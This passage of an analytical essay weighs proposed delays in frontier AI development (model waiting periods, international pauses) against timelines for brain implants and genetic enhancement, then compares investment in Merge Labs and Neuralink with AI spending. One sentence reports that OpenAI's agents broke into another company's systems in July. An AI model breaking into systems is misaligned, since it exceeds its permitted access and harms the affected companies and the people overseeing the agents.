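Amodei's other proposal, which would do more, is for companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence.

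| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 4 weeks to TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 3.5–5 months to TED-AI | Lifland |

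*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. On the figures used above, an extra 126 days during the takeoff would allow about nine months' worth of ordinary implant research, which is useful but not enough to finish a project with ten years to go.

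The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would postpone superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. An implant that would normally take 15 years could be ready by the end of 2039 if AI did its share of the work only 1.3 times as fast, but a child conceived in 2027 would still be about 12 by then.

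Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement with no fixed end date. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. It is the only one of these proposals that could last long enough for genetically enhanced children to grow up and do the work.

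Lifland doubts that the United States could slow down long enough on its own, because its lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks alignment needs. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be good.

AI companies face a similar problem with each other, because a company that stops alone may lose the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

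Outsiders have doubted that the companies are sincere about slowing down. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against him, but Lifland estimates it at only a few days. Byrnes is pessimistic about slowing AI for a different reason. If his new algorithm can run on a gaming computer, tens of thousands of people will be able to train it, and limits on large data centres won't stop them.

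### Where the money goes

Altman has backed both paths, and his reasons go back to his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that people had already begun to merge with machines, through phones and social media feeds that influence what they do and how they feel. He expected the merge to go much further, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought this was probably the best outcome available, because people would likely end up in conflict with a separate, smarter species.

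In January 2026, Sam Altman became a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched with a seed round of roughly $250 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI had joined the round and said Altman was involved in the lab in a personal capacity. Because Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, the investment may not reflect OpenAI's independent judgement of the technology.

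Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue, and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Two of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, have helped show that a monkey's intended movements can be predicted by using ultrasound to measure changes in blood flow. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond to brain activity, so a fast interface would need molecules that react much more quickly. Getting them into enough human neurons, perhaps by gene therapy, would require long safety trials.

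OpenAI expects AI to speed up the lab's biology and engineering, and to infer users' intentions from weak, noisy signals. That fits the third row of the grid, in which AI improves gradually and helps develop the interface. OpenAI also describes the interface as a way for anyone to interact with AI, so the investment makes sense as a way to win customers even if the device never makes anyone smarter.

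Musk has companies on both paths too. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and his AI company, xAI, raised $20 billion in January 2026. Much of this is other investors' money, and the rounds cover different periods, so the comparison below is only rough.

| Backer | Enhancement | Everything else | Enhancement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's companies | $650 million for Neuralink | $20 billion for xAI | 3% |
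| Altman's companies | About $250 million for Merge Labs | $40 billion for OpenAI in its 2025 round | 0.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2–4 million | $18–36 million | 10% |

Ten per cent of a small fund is very little money. Merge Labs' seed round was about 80 times the size of the fund's enhancement grants. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $500 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. Chinese brain-interface companies had raised $1.4 billion by mid-September, which is about one day of that spending.

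These shares are not probabilities. Investors fund AI because it already earns a lot, and a young field like brain interfaces might not be able to use 100 times as much money. Someone can also invest in Neuralink because they expect it to sell implants to paralysed patients, without any view on superintelligence.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are much closer to a hedge, because the fund doesn't need to earn a return. The 10 per cent it gives to enhancement is a reasonable share for someone who expects AI to arrive first but isn't sure. A donor who was confident of a one-year takeoff by 2028, and saw no chance of a pause, would have little reason to fund enhancement.
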